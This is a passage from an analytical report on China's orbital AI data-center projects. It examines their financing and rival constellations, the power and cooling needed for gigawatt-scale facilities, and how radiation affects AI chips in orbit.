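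The figures of one and 16 gigawatts are consistent if each center has about a gigawatt. China in Space's *China Seriously Backs Space-Based Compute With Over 57 Billion Yuan Financed* describes the design as 16 gigawatt-scale data centers connected by lasers. A single center would then be about the size of CASC's plan, and the full Beijing plan would be roughly 16 times as large.

"Megawatt-scale" is almost certainly a mistake. In the same sentence, Xinhua reports that the institute expects its center to have more computing capacity than all of China's present data centers combined. Tang puts that amount at 400,000 petaflops. H100 chips and their servers would need about 260 megawatts to deliver it if the figure counts 8-bit operations, or about 520 if it counts 16-bit ones. A few megawatts would be far too little. The Chinese words for megawatt (兆瓦) and gigawatt (吉瓦) differ by one character,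 so somebody probably mistranslated or mistyped the unit.

The computing targets look much less reliable than the power figures. According to Tang, the institute expects 1,000 petaflops within three years and 400,000 by 2030. The first figure is about what Zhejiang Lab wants from its whole thousand-satellite network in 2032. To reach the second, the institute would have to expand its capacity 400-fold in about two years, before mass production had begun. Xinhua instead gives 2035 as the year for the comparison with China's data centers, which fits the three stages better. Tang, or the Beijing Daily report Tang relied on, may have given the wrong year for the final target.

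### The first test satellite

The institute's first satellite, Chenguang-1, launched from Jiuquan on 24 July 2026, Beijing time. The institute had planned to launch it in late 2025 or early 2026, and TechRepublic still had no confirmed date in late April. Outrocket's launch record, *Chenguang-1*, lists the flight as a success and dates it to 23 July because it uses universal time. The satellite shared its Lijian-1 rocket with four others, including the two that Zhejiang Lab's partners added to the Three-Body constellation.

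Engineers will use Chenguang-1 to test how servers, a computing platform and a thermal control system perform in orbit, according to Yicai Global. Zhang told reporters that the satellite's computing capacity is "not large" and comparable to one server on the ground.

He also intends it as the standard module for the future data center, which is harder to believe. An AI server with eight H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so a gigawatt data center would need about 100,000 modules carrying one such server each. It would need two million if he meant ordinary servers, which may draw 500 watts. No one is likely to dock that many spacecraft together. The institute will need modules hundreds or thousands of times more powerful, and its engineers can learn only a little from Chenguang-1 about how to cool them.

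### What the $8.4 billion consists of

Orbital Chenguang completed its first funding round on 20 April 2026, selling shares to eight investors, including Haisong Capital and Cathay Capital, for an undisclosed amount. At the same time, it reported strategic credit lines of 57.7 billion yuan (about $8.4 billion) from twelve banks. These include the Bank of Beijing and two of the country's largest state-owned lenders, Bank of China and Agricultural Bank of China.

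Many reports treated the credit as money the company had raised. China in Space put "Over 57 Billion Yuan Financed" in its headline, and Semafor's *China bets on data centers in space* (2026) called the credit lines "financing commitments". But TechRepublic noted that they are not capital the company can use immediately. The law firm Milbank (2026) listed the share sale and the credit separately in its review of the month's deals, and did not state the value of the share sale.

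A credit line is the most a bank is prepared to lend. The company receives nothing until it asks for a loan, and with broad "strategic" lines like these, the bank usually reviews each request separately and can refuse it. If Orbital Chenguang borrowed 200 million yuan at 3% for a test satellite, it would owe 6 million yuan a year in interest and eventually the 200 million, whether or not the satellite worked. If shareholders provided the money instead, the company would not have to repay them if the satellite failed.

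If the company borrowed the full 57.7 billion at that rate, it would owe about 1.7 billion yuan a year in interest. That is more than twice the 2025 revenue of ADA Space, which has been selling satellites and related services for years and took in 703 million yuan. Orbital Chenguang has a single test satellite and no orbital computing service to sell. A cautious bank would also want something it could seize if the borrower defaulted, and a satellite is very poor collateral. The loans are therefore more likely to pay for factories and other equipment on the ground, at least at first.

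The identifiable cash is much smaller. China in Space reports at least 140 million yuan of earlier backing for the Astro-future Institute from the computer maker Lenovo and the Beijing city government, about a quarter of one percent of the credit lines. The April share sale brought in additional money, but probably nowhere near billions of yuan, since companies usually announce sums that large.

The credit lines still suggest that Beijing's officials favor the project, since twelve banks would probably not have publicly backed it otherwise. Gong Weimi, deputy director of the Zhongguancun administration, promised in November that the city would increase its support, according to Tang. Neither the banks nor the city has published how much they will pay out, or when.

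### Other companies looking for capital

Zhongke Tiansuan, also called Comospace, has a nearer deadline. The start-up wants 10,000 graphics processors in orbit by 2030, powered by a solar array of one square kilometer, and has raised hundreds of millions of yuan, according to Caixin Global (2026). With cells that convert 30% of sunlight into electricity, an array of that size would produce about 400 megawatts, roughly 30 times the 13 megawatts that 10,000 H100 chips and their servers need. The company may intend the array for a later expansion, or the reported area may be wrong.

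Xinhua reported in December 2025 that Zhongke Tiansuan's Aurora 1000 computer had logged more than 1,000 days aboard a Jilin-1 satellite. The company was founded only in June 2024, so the computer must have been launched before then, presumably as part of the founders' earlier work. It is still useful evidence that a Chinese computer can survive for years in orbit. The company planned to test a more powerful successor, Aurora 5000, in 2026, and it has agreed with two other firms to fly a pair of high-power computing satellites by March 2027.

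ADA Space has had to disclose more about its finances because it wants to sell shares in Hong Kong. It first applied in early 2025. The Bamboo Works reported then that the company had lost 214 million yuan in the first nine months of 2024, nearly twice as much as a year earlier, and that one customer in Sichuan provided 73% of its revenue. When it applied again in May 2026, revenue was growing well, but 63% of the 2025 total came from products that use satellite data on the ground, such as digital city models. To comply with Chinese rules on foreign investment, the company has had to give up its mapping licence and part of that business.

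The company's public roadmap calls for 2,800 satellites, but it promises prospective shareholders only a first hundred by 2028 and tells them that the network does not depend on reaching any fixed size. Reaching a hundred depends on further government approvals. The national planning commission has so far approved 60, including the twelve launched in May 2025.

ADA Space would spend the proceeds of its share sale on a new satellite center in Shenzhen, research, acquisitions, repaying bank loans and general expenses. The research budget covers nine test satellites with a combined 339 POPS, about as much as 170 H100 chips. The two largest would have 128 POPS each and would produce roughly 45 kilowatts of heat with chips of the H100's generation. These two would be more relevant to a gigawatt facility than any satellite now in orbit. But ADA Space has not set aside any of the proceeds for a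 production run of Star Compute satellites, so it will have to find most of the money for its constellation elsewhere.

### Shanghai's Xingshu network

Shanghai presented its own project, Xingshu (星枢, "star hub"), at the World AI Conference on 18 July 2026. Fudan University is developing it with Shanghai Xingshu Tiansuan Space Technology. They will launch two computing satellites and twelve edge-computing satellites in a trial phase. A commercial phase would bring the totals to 50 computing satellites and 100 edge-computing satellites, and the finished network would have about 1,000 satellites.

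In July, the organisers showed the first satellites to the public. *Shanghai showcases satellites of its space-based computing network for AI* (朱, 2026) uses "unveiled" for the event and puts the launch in the future. Some of the confusion about whether the satellites have launched comes from headlines. *China's space-computing race moves beyond single satellites* (Yu, 2026), published in September, had the subtitle "Shanghai's gigawatt-scale AI ambition lands in orbit". That phrase is weak evidence of a launch because it comes with no date, rocket or satellite. No launch since July has been confirmed.

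The "gigawatt-scale" in that subtitle is also doubtful. Neither 朱 nor Ling's *China targets new space-based computing network* (2026) gives a power figure for Xingshu. A thousand satellites would need a megawatt each to reach a gigawatt, and the uses Ling lists (weather forecasts, disaster warnings, and monitoring of ports and power grids) would require far less. Ling sees the project as an attempt to process data that originate in space, whereas the American company SpaceX regards orbit as a way around the limits on Earth.

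Xingshu has a clearer idea of how to charge than most of its rivals. Chi Nan, a professor of optical communications at Fudan, said that governments, researchers and companies would be able to rent its computing power by the hour. Customers already rent computers on the ground this way, so they would understand the offer and could compare prices.

### A university's satellites and an innovation center

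Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications has worked on this longer than the others, having started the Tiansuan constellation in 2021. In late August 2026 it announced that the satellites were offering a regular experimental service. Users submit a task, and the system installs the software on a satellite, runs it, monitors it and returns the result without an engineer handling each step, according to Xinhua's *China's space-based computing cloud starts regular in-orbit services* (2026).

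Ling counted eight satellites launched by 24 July, out of a planned 300, but Xinhua reported 16 on 31 August. The larger number most likely includes satellites that partners built for other purposes. Nanosats.eu's database entry *Yuanguang (Tiansuan constellation)* lists one, a small spacecraft that the company Spacety launched in December 2020 to study friction and wear in space. It had been in orbit for some time before the university founded the constellation it now belongs to. Eight is probably the better number for comparing the sizes of Chinese constellations.

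The university reports more than 100 users and hundreds of computing jobs, or a few per user on average. Global Times' *World's first space-based computing cloud enters routine on-orbit service* (2026) presents this as a new stage in commercialization, but the service is still experimental, and neither Global Times nor Xinhua mentions a price or a paying customer. The service is closer to a working demonstration than a single trial is, because outside users can return with new tasks. The evidence would be more convincing if the university published how much power the computers draw and for how long.

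The university has published an efficiency figure of 10 tokens per joule. A token is a word or part of a word that a language model processes, and a joule is the energy a one-watt device uses in a second. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take 30 joules, as much as a 10-watt lamp uses in three seconds. But small models need much less energy per token than large ones, so nobody can compare this figure with one for a data center on the ground without knowing which model the university ran.

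The university also gives the network's "service coverage" as just over 10%. That could be a share of the Earth's surface or of the day, but either way most users would have no satellite available most of the time. Xinhua and Global Times claim global coverage as one of the main advantages of space computing, but this network does not provide it yet.

The same university leads the Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center, together with companies in the field. The city approved it in June 2026 and opened it on 29 June. It combines a company with an alliance of universities, research institutes and firms, and has 108 "initial prospective members", according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center Unveiled* (2026). Thirty experts advise it. At the opening, the organisers released an open standard for satellite operating systems and a trial version of a platform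 on which companies can test their software in orbit. Two new ground stations for Tiansuan, in Beijing and Hefei, also went into service at the opening.

The center could save small companies a lot of duplicated work. If satellites from different makers accept the same software, customers can move tasks between networks, and start-ups do not have to write their own operating systems. But the center's research is for satellites with scarce power, not gigawatt-scale facilities. Xinhua's *Beijing Approves Space Computing Industry Innovation Center* (2026) lists six research areas, including chips, satellite platforms and AI models that run "under constrained power conditions", but not the huge solar arrays or assembly in orbit that a gigawatt-scale facility would need.

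### One national plan or several

TechRepublic wrote that Orbital Chenguang looked like part of a coordinated national effort. There is some coordination, and the central government clearly likes the idea. CGTN (2026) reported that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and more than a dozen institutions and companies launched a joint initiative for a "computing satellite network" on 26 January 2026, three days before CASC spoke in Shanghai. In April, Yu Guobin, a deputy director in the state agency that oversees the defense industry, publicly praised space computing as a way around the energy and land limits of ground data centers.

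The projects look more like competitors than partners. Xingshu, the Three-Body constellation and CASC's Lingjing each aim for about 1,000 satellites, ADA Space wants 2,800, and the Tiansuan constellation would add 300. If all five succeeded, China would have about 6,100 satellites in overlapping networks. Only Zhejiang Lab and ADA Space are known to share any satellites. Even Beijing supports two separate efforts, one under the Astro-future Institute for very large facilities and one under the university for small satellites and common standards.

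Investors have also backed rival companies. The state-backed fund Shenzhen Capital Group owned 3.9% of ADA Space when The Bamboo Works examined the company in 2025, and it has also invested in Zhongke Tiansuan. The government would have less reason to finance two rivals if it had already chosen a builder. The national five-year plan provides for a national satellite internet constellation, but no equivalent for computing is known. The effort is better described as several competing local programmes encouraged by the central government than as a single national plan.

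Having several competitors works well enough in the early stages, since nobody knows which design will work and small satellites are cheap to try. It is poorly suited to building a gigawatt of capacity, which would require someone to put most of the available money and rockets into one design. None of the competitors currently has the authority or the cash to make the others give way.

CASC might build the larger facilities, but its role is still unclear. In April, China in Space discussed whether the company would build orbital computers itself, perhaps drawing on its work on space solar power stations, or mainly organise commercial firms. As far as public reports show, CASC has neither funded nor launched anything specifically for its gigawatt plan since January. Lingjing, its one detailed project in the field, is mainly for observing the Earth. But CASC has built the modules of China's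 space station and docked them in orbit, and the Beijing plan depends on this skill, which Orbital Chenguang has yet to acquire.

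## Powering and cooling a data center in orbit

A gigawatt data center in orbit would need several square kilometers of solar panels to run its computers and more than one square kilometer of radiators to shed their heat. Both areas grow in proportion to the power the chips draw.

### Staying in sunlight

A satellite in an ordinary low orbit passes through the Earth's shadow on every circuit. At a height of 550 km, it spends up to 36 minutes of each 95-minute orbit in shadow, according to *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Over five years, its batteries would charge and discharge about 27,000 times.

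A dawn-dusk orbit avoids most of this. The satellite passes nearly over the poles and follows the line between day and night, so the Sun shines on it from the side all the way round. To keep the satellite on that line as the Earth moves around the Sun, the plane of the orbit must turn by about one degree a day. The gravity of the bulge at the Earth's equator turns it at this rate if the orbit has the right tilt, which is about 98 degrees to the equator at an altitude of 600 km. If the plane didn't turn, the satellite would be crossing the noon and midnight sides of the Earth after three months.

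The alignment isn't perfect, because the Earth's axis is tilted by 23.4 degrees and the orbit is tilted about 8 degrees away from the poles. Around one of the two solstices these tilts add up, and a low satellite passes through the Earth's shadow near one pole. Turyshev's table of orbits gives roughly zero shadow for a dawn-dusk orbit at 600 km. But the same study's eclipse equation gives about 21 minutes of shadow per 97-minute orbit at the worst time of year, and some shadow on every orbit for about three months. At 700 to 800 km, the height the Beijing institute has chosen, the worst case is 17 to 19 minutes per orbit.

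Only a much higher orbit stays in sunlight all year. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) puts the lowest such orbit at about 1,600 km, which leaves a small margin over the 1,400 km or so that geometry alone requires. Radiation is stronger at that height, and the orbit is harder for a rocket to reach.

At lower altitudes, the satellites have to carry batteries or stop computing while in shadow. If a gigawatt of computing needs another quarter of a gigawatt for pumps, radios and other equipment, getting through 21 minutes of shadow takes about 430 megawatt-hours. Batteries wear out faster if they are drained completely, and they lose capacity with age. With Turyshev's allowances for both, the satellites would need about 670 megawatt-hours of battery capacity when new, equivalent to 11,000 electric cars with 60-kilowatt-hour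 packs.

At 600 km, pausing the computers while a satellite is in Earth's shadow would lose only about 4% of a year's computing. That seems acceptable for work that can wait, and the operator could send urgent requests to satellites in sunlight. The satellites would still need batteries, though smaller ones, to keep the electronics powered and the coolant from freezing.

### Sizing the solar array

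Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts per square meter. Good space solar cells, usually made of gallium arsenide, turn about 30% of that into electricity, or about 408 watts per square meter. Supplying a gigawatt to the chips would therefore take about 2.5 square kilometers of cells if no power were lost on the way.

In practice, the losses are large. Turyshev calculates them for one megawatt of computing, and the table shows the results multiplied by a thousand.

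| Step | Running total |
|---|---|
| Power that reaches the computers | 1.00 GW |
| Add 25% for pumps, radios and other equipment | 1.25 GW |
| Allow for 8% lost in conversion and wiring | 1.36 GW |
| Add power to recharge batteries, with 5% of the time in shadow | 1.44 GW |
| Allow for panels that fade to 85% of their first output | 1.69 GW when new |
| Divide by 300 watts per square meter | 5.64 square kilometers |

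The last step uses 300 watts instead of 408 to allow for gaps between cells, imperfect pointing and the effect of heat on the cells. The result is more than twice the simple estimate. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) lists the newest roll-out arrays on the International Space Station at 28 kilowatts each. A gigawatt data center would need about 60,000 of them.

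Chinese satellite makers may prefer silicon cells, which are less efficient but much cheaper. A manufacturer in Changsha expects its mass-produced silicon panels to cost at least 80% less than gallium arsenide ones, according to 湖南日报's *空天动能：让卫星用上可靠的“能量心脏”* (2026). 陈 (2026) reported in *6颗算力卫星发射升空 星瀚聚能太阳翼电池阵批量交付入轨* that another Chinese maker's silicon cells are 19.5% efficient in space sunlight. At that efficiency, generating a gigawatt takes about 3.8 square kilometers of cells before any losses. Silicon also loses more efficiency in heat than gallium arsenide does. Gaalema and colleagues show that the efficiency of thin silicon cells falls from 20% at 25 °C to 15.5% at 85 °C.

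Durability looks like a smaller problem. 陈 reports that the second maker's cells lost less than 5% of their output in their first 24 months on another satellite, which is consistent with the 15% loss that Turyshev allows over a full working life. The temperature of a panel that passes in and out of shadow swings between about −100 °C and 100 °C, and repeated swings can crack cells and joints. Limiting these swings is another advantage of the dawn-dusk orbit.

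Factory capacity may be a tighter limit than the cells. According to 湖南日报, the Changsha company plans production lines for 200,000 square meters of panels a year. At that rate, making the 3.8 square kilometers of panels would take 19 years. CASC would need several manufacturers of that size, or a few much larger ones, to deliver them within its plan period.

### Why cold space does not cool for free

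The near-vacuum around a satellite insulates it like a vacuum flask, so a data center in orbit would not cool itself just because space is cold. Computers on the ground lose heat to air or water, but a satellite has almost nothing around it to carry heat away. It can lose heat only as infrared light, and it needs a large surface to radiate it. It would not need the water and chillers that many data centers on the ground use.

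The amount of heat a surface radiates follows the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

power per area = ε × σ × T⁴

Here ε is the emissivity, which measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect black one, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/(m²·K⁴), and T is the surface temperature in kelvins. At 300 K (27 °C) and an emissivity of 0.9, a flat panel radiates about 413 watts per square meter from each face, or about 830 from both. Getting rid of a gigawatt therefore takes about 1.2 square kilometers of panel, and 10 kilowatts takes about 12 square meters.

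Because of the fourth power, even a modest rise in temperature shrinks the panel a good deal.

| Panel temperature | Heat shed by a two-sided panel | Panel for 10 kilowatts | Panel for a gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 830 W/m² | 12 m² | 1.2 km² |
| 320 K (47 °C) | 1,070 W/m² | 9.3 m² | 0.93 km² |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 1,530 W/m² | 6.5 m² | 0.65 km² |
| 400 K (127 °C) | 2,610 W/m² | 3.8 m² | 0.38 km² |

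These figures assume that the panel faces empty space and absorbs no heat, but near Earth it absorbs some. Gaalema and colleagues calculate that Earth's infrared radiation adds about 34 watts per square meter to the back of a sun-facing panel at 600 km. If both faces of a 300 K radiator absorbed that much, its net output would fall to about 760 watts per square meter, and radiating a gigawatt would require 1.3 square kilometers.

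Direct sunlight would add much more heat. A radiator facing the Sun, with a white coating that absorbs a fifth of the light, would take in about 270 watts per square meter, and the gigawatt radiator would have to grow to about 2 square kilometers. Designers therefore keep the radiator edge-on to the Sun or in the shade of the solar array. This is easier in a dawn-dusk orbit, where the Sun always shines from nearly the same side, though the radiator also has to avoid heat from the back of the array.

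Turyshev combines these effects in a more realistic case. The radiators run at 350 K and absorb 150 watts per square meter, the pumps and other equipment add heat, and the rest of the satellite partly blocks the radiators' view of space. One megawatt of computing then needs 2,500 square meters of radiating surface, and a gigawatt needs 2.5 square kilometers. The formula counts each face separately, so panels that radiate from both sides would cover about 1.25 square kilometers for a gigawatt. That is almost the same as the simple estimate at 300 K, because running the radiators hotter roughly offsets the added heat and the blocked view.

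### The chips limit the temperature

A radiator can't be hotter than the coolant that feeds it, and the coolant has to be cooler than the chips. Nvidia designed Rubin, a recent AI chip, for coolant at 45 °C. Gaalema and colleagues estimated that with coolant at 60 °C, Rubin would have to run at a lower clock speed to avoid overheating, and that at 85 °C it would have to run 43% slower than at 45 °C. These estimates extrapolate from a single published operating point, so they should be tested on real chips.

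If these estimates are roughly right, a hotter radiator saves much less area than the fourth-power law suggests. Hot transistors leak more current, so processing each token takes about 29% more energy at 60 °C than at 45 °C, while the radiator sheds only about 20% more heat per square meter. For the same amount of AI work, the operator would need a slightly larger radiator at 60 °C and a solar array about 29% larger. Chips like these could not use radiator panels at 400 K (127 °C) without a heat pump to raise the temperature, which would use still more power.

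### Small satellites, large platforms or combined panels

CASC has not published a design. Engineers elsewhere have worked out three broad approaches, which differ mainly in how far the heat must travel and how much of the data center a single failure could disable.

| Approach | Worked-out example | Number for a gigawatt | Path of the heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small satellites | Turyshev: 100 kilowatts each | 10,000, plus satellites that relay data | Liquid loop to unfolding radiators |
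| Large platforms | Bargatin and colleagues: chains of about 20 megawatts | 50 | Short water loop in each 2-kilowatt unit |
| Panels that combine cells, chips and radiator | Gaalema and colleagues: 16 megawatts per satellite | About 63 | Vapor inside the panel, less than a meter |

On Turyshev's assumptions, a 100-kilowatt satellite would need about 560 square meters of solar array, roughly the area of two tennis courts, and 125 square meters of two-sided radiator. A rocket could carry it folded, and robots would not have to assemble it in orbit. A gigawatt data center would use 10,000 of these satellites, so losing one would reduce its capacity by a ten-thousandth. But every satellite needs its own engine, navigation and radios, and chips on different satellites can exchange data only by laser. Google's proposed Suncatcher system would keep 81 satellites within a kilometer of a central point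 to shorten the laser links.

A large platform could share equipment and connect its chips by cable. But putting all the computers in one hall, as on the ground, would be a poor idea because of the amount of coolant it would have to circulate. To remove a gigawatt of heat with water that warms by 10°C, the pumps would have to move 24 tonnes of water every second. A platform made of docked modules would probably need either a separate cooling loop for each module or leakproof coolant joints between modules.

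Punctures are another reason to divide the loops. Tiny meteoroids and bits of debris hit large surfaces more often than small ones. If a loop with 100 square meters of radiator had a 1% chance of a puncture each year, a single loop with 10,000 square meters would have a 63% chance. Turyshev concludes that megawatt-class radiators need separate sections with valves between them, so that one hole disables only a small part.

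Bargatin and colleagues propose a large platform that wouldn't need to be assembled. Thousands of small units would hang on a tether pointing towards the Earth, kept taut by the slight difference in gravity and orbital motion between its ends. A tether only has to resist being pulled, so it can be lighter than a conventional frame, which has to be stiff enough not to buckle. A 2-megawatt chain would be a few kilometers long and a 20-megawatt one a few tens of kilometers. Each 2-kilowatt unit would have its own radiator of about 6 square meters. A small engine would pull the chain out of its container, and the chain would have three parallel tethers so that it holds together if a meteoroid cuts one. In a simulation of a 0.1-gram meteoroid hitting a solar panel, a chain of 101 units twisted by only about 0.3 degrees. The design looks robust against small impacts, but kilometers of connected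 electronics could tangle as they unreel, and a computer model of the finished chain can't test for that.

Gaalema and colleagues propose a cooling design without pumps. Each of their panels is 1.7 meters square, with solar cells on the front, a computer in the middle and a radiator on the back. Heat from the computer boils a little water in a flat sealed chamber, the vapor spreads and condenses across the back, and a wick returns the water. Each 2.9-square-meter panel would supply 1 kilowatt for computing, and 16,000 of them would form a strip 20 meters wide and 2.2 kilometers long. The back would run at about 35 °C, cool enough for the chips to work fast and efficiently. The American start-up Sophia Space is developing tiles on a similar principle.

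This is the most elegant thermal design of the three but the least tested. It needs custom chips, cells and radiators, and it spreads the chips over two kilometers. Gaalema and colleagues assume that a dawn-dusk orbit at 1,000 km has no shadow, but near one solstice a spacecraft there would spend up to about 13 minutes of each orbit in shadow. Panels this thin hold so little heat that, without a heater, the water inside would probably begin to freeze within several minutes.

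For the first few megawatts, small satellites are the safest choice, because Chinese companies already build them and can learn from each batch. Large platforms become more attractive if customers want to train big models, which requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. The Beijing institute, which plans to dock modules together, is betting on demand for that kind of work.

### ADA Space's 10-kilowatt test

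The closest Chinese experiment to this problem is the 10-kilowatt-class cooling system on ADA Space's October satellites, which pumps liquid to large radiators that unfold in orbit. The company announced the first results on 25 November, as reported in 智通财经's *国星宇航(06935)公布星算计划02组AI智算星座的第三方在轨测试情况* (2026). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology confirmed that the cooling loop and the radiator were working normally and could cool a 10-kilowatt computer running continuously.

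This is a real advance on a few hundred watts of computing per satellite. The main cooling loops of the International Space Station can already shed about 70 kilowatts, however, so it is new only for a small commercial satellite. The announcement also omits key engineering figures: the radiator's area and temperature, how much heat it actually shed, and for how long. The phrase "could meet the needs" may mean that the computers ran at 10 kilowatts, or that engineers calculated the capacity from a test at lower power.

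The computing results suggest that at least one satellite used substantial power. 智通财经 reports that one is rated at 32 petaflops at 8-bit precision. That is about as fast as 16 H100 chips, which would draw about 11 kilowatts, though more efficient chips would draw less. The satellites trained a language model with 32 billion parameters, and the longest continuous run within one orbit lasted 45 minutes and 33 seconds.

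A run of that length is decent evidence that the cooling works, if the chips were near full power. Ten kilowatts for 45 minutes would warm a 500-kilogram block of aluminum by about 60 degrees if no heat escaped, so the radiator must have shed much of the heat. But a satellite of that size would need several hours to reach a steady temperature, so the run was too short to show that the computers could operate continuously.

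Most of the eight satellites probably do not need 10 kilowatts of cooling. ADA Space now puts the Star Compute programme's total computing capacity at about 50 POPS. The first twelve satellites account for 5 POPS and the large satellite for 32, which leaves about 13 for the other seven. That is about 2 POPS each, far less than the 10 each that the company had planned.

The size of the solar panels supports the same conclusion. According to 陈, six of the eight satellites have just over 4 square meters of silicon cells each, enough for about 1.1 kilowatts in full sunlight. Such a panel would need roughly seven hours of direct sun to store the energy for 45 minutes at 10 kilowatts. To run that load continuously, a satellite would need about 38 square meters of the same cells, even without shadow or losses. No array area is available for the other two satellites, which presumably include the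 large one.

CASC could in principle reach a gigawatt by building 100,000 copies of a 10-kilowatt satellite, each with about 12 square meters of radiator. The challenge in cooling them would then be mainly manufacturing and launching enough hardware. With 100-kilowatt satellites, CASC would need only a tenth as many, but someone would first have to make a cooling system ten times as large work in orbit. ADA Space's test is a good start for either approach.

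### How failure would show

Suppose a 10-kilowatt satellite has two radiator wings of 6 square meters each, and one does not unfold. The other would have to reach 84 °C to shed all the heat, which is too hot for the chips. If the coolant can go no higher than 60 °C, the working wing can shed at most about 7.5 kilowatts, and the operator would have to cut the computing load by a quarter for the rest of the satellite's life. Engineers would know within hours of switching on the computers, but the public might learn only that the satellite was doing less than planned.

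A leak develops more slowly. The pressure in the loop drops, the pump begins to draw in vapor, and the chips get hotter at the same workload. If there are valves between sections, the operator can shut off the damaged part and keep the computers running at lower power. In a satellite with a single loop, the computers may have to stop while the cameras and radios keep working, and the operator could still accurately describe the satellite as "in operation".

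Overheating can also go unnoticed in a satellite's rated speed. Chips slow down when they get too hot, and a rating in petaflops doesn't show how often this happens. Short demonstrations miss the problem too, because they end before the satellite has warmed up. Average power over several days is much harder to inflate. A satellite that computes at 10 kilowatts for 45 minutes of every 95-minute orbit averages less than 5 kilowatts, so supplying a continuous gigawatt would take more than twice as many satellites as it would if each ran at 10 kilowatts all the time.

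## Choosing chips that work in space and that China can obtain

Ordinary AI chips can probably work for five years in low Earth orbit behind about a centimeter of aluminum, though they will make more errors than on the ground. Getting enough of them is the harder problem for China, because the United States restricts sales of the best ones and Chinese factories cannot yet fill their orders from companies on the ground.

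### How radiation harms a chip

Satellites orbit above the atmosphere, which stops most of the radiation that arrives from space. Fast protons and heavier atomic nuclei pass through a satellite's walls into the electronics, where a single particle can leave enough electric charge to flip a bit from 0 to 1. If it flips the leading bit of the eight-bit number 5, the number becomes 133. An AI model contains billions of numbers and often gives the same answer with one of them wrong, but a flipped bit in an instruction or a memory address can crash the computer.

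A particle can also cause latch-up, a short circuit inside the chip that persists after the particle has gone. The satellite then has to cut power to the chip before the current burns it out.

Other damage develops over years, as charge builds up in the chip's insulating layers and the transistors start to leak current or switch at the wrong voltage. Engineers measure this accumulated dose in rads, where one rad is a hundredth of a joule of energy absorbed per kilogram of material. Shielding is effective at reducing the dose because it stops the many slower particles, but the fastest ones get through any shield light enough to launch and still flip bits.

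Aluminum shielding 10 millimeters thick weighs 27 kilograms per square meter. A box of that thickness around a server 80 cm long, 50 cm wide and 30 cm high would weigh about 43 kilograms. Doubling the thickness would not increase protection in proportion to the added weight, partly because shielding can generate secondary radiation, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Infrastructure in Space*.

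### Hardened chips or ordinary ones

Radiation-hardened chips have sturdier, often duplicated circuits, so a stray particle does less harm. SpaceX's Starlink satellites carry hardened versions of a small controller and a programmable AMD chip, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). The paper rules out hardened chips for AI in orbit because they are expensive, slower than ordinary chips and several manufacturing generations behind them.

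That is right for the processors that run AI models, but a satellite does not have to use the same kind of chip throughout. Li and colleagues suggest choosing the chip for each function separately. A small hardened computer could steer the satellite, manage its power and restart an AI chip that has frozen. The AI chips could then be ordinary, because an occasional wrong word in an answer does little harm.

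Ordinary chips already get some protection from error-correcting memory, which stores a few extra check bits with each group of data. These usually let it repair one flipped bit and detect two, but they don't catch mistakes in arithmetic. An operator can catch those by running a calculation three times and taking the majority answer, but a gigawatt data center that did this for everything would complete only a third as much work.

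Protecting only the sensitive parts of a model takes much less computing than protecting all of it. *Testing the robustness of new AI technology for image processing*, from ISIS Neutron and Muon Source, describes beam tests of image-recognition models on a small Google chip. More complex models were more prone to errors. Errors in the layer that first converts the picture into numbers did the most harm, and the researchers could make that layer more robust with little extra computing.

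### Google's beam tests

The best public measurements for a large AI chip come from Google's Suncatcher project. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a Trillium TPU, an AI processor that Google makes for its own data centers, ran AI models in a proton beam. The paper estimates that the chip would absorb about 150 rads a year in a dawn-dusk orbit behind 10 millimeters of aluminum, or 750 rads in five years. The beam, at its lowest setting, delivers that five-year dose in just over six hours.

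The chip easily withstood the accumulated dose. Its high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor, first showed irregularities at 2,000 rads, nearly three times the five-year dose. One chip received 15,000 rads without a permanent failure from the dose.

Single particles caused more trouble. The table converts Google's figures into the rates to expect at 150 rads a year.

| Fault | Average dose per fault | Expected rate in orbit |
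|---|---|---|
| Wrong result with no warning ("silent" error) | 14 to 20 rads | About 9 a year per chip |
| Memory error that the check bits cannot repair | 44 rads | About 3 a year per chip |
| Crash of the TPU | 5,000 rads | One in 33 years per chip |
| Crash of the host computer, from its processor | 450 rads | One in 3 years |
| Crash of the host computer, from its memory | 400 rads | One in 2.7 years |

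Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that radiation would silently corrupt about one in three million answers from a chip that answers one request a second, a rate hardly any user would notice.

Errors are a bigger problem in training because thousands of chips work on one calculation for weeks. At these rates, a job on 10,000 chips would suffer a silent error about every six minutes and an unrepairable memory error about every 15 minutes. Such memory errors halted Google's test programs. Unless the software could work around a failed chip, the job would have to restart more than 90 times a day, so it would need to save its progress every few minutes. Google's researchers leave open how well training would tolerate silent errors.

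Google Research's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* calls the results promising, which is fair as far as the accumulated dose goes. But the beam contained only protons, and the heavier nuclei in cosmic rays deposit far more energy along their path and are more likely to cause latch-up. A test in orbit would expose chips to both, and Google plans to launch two prototype satellites with the company Planet by early 2027.

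### Ordinary chips already in orbit

A Chinese satellite provides some of that evidence for smaller chips. Li and colleagues flew two Raspberry Pi computers and two Atlas 200 DK boards, which carry a small Huawei AI processor, on a satellite at about 490 km. None of the chips was hardened against radiation. Over several months the team observed no radiation errors, but overheating stopped tasks twice. They conclude that heat and energy limit computing in low orbit before radiation does.

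That conclusion is convincing for a few small chips over a few months. Two chips with the TPU's error rate would have made about six silent errors in four months of constant work, but the Atlas processors are much smaller, so radiation hits them less often, and they did not run constantly. Silent errors are also easy to miss unless somebody repeats the calculation. Errors that are rare on each chip would happen daily across a large fleet.

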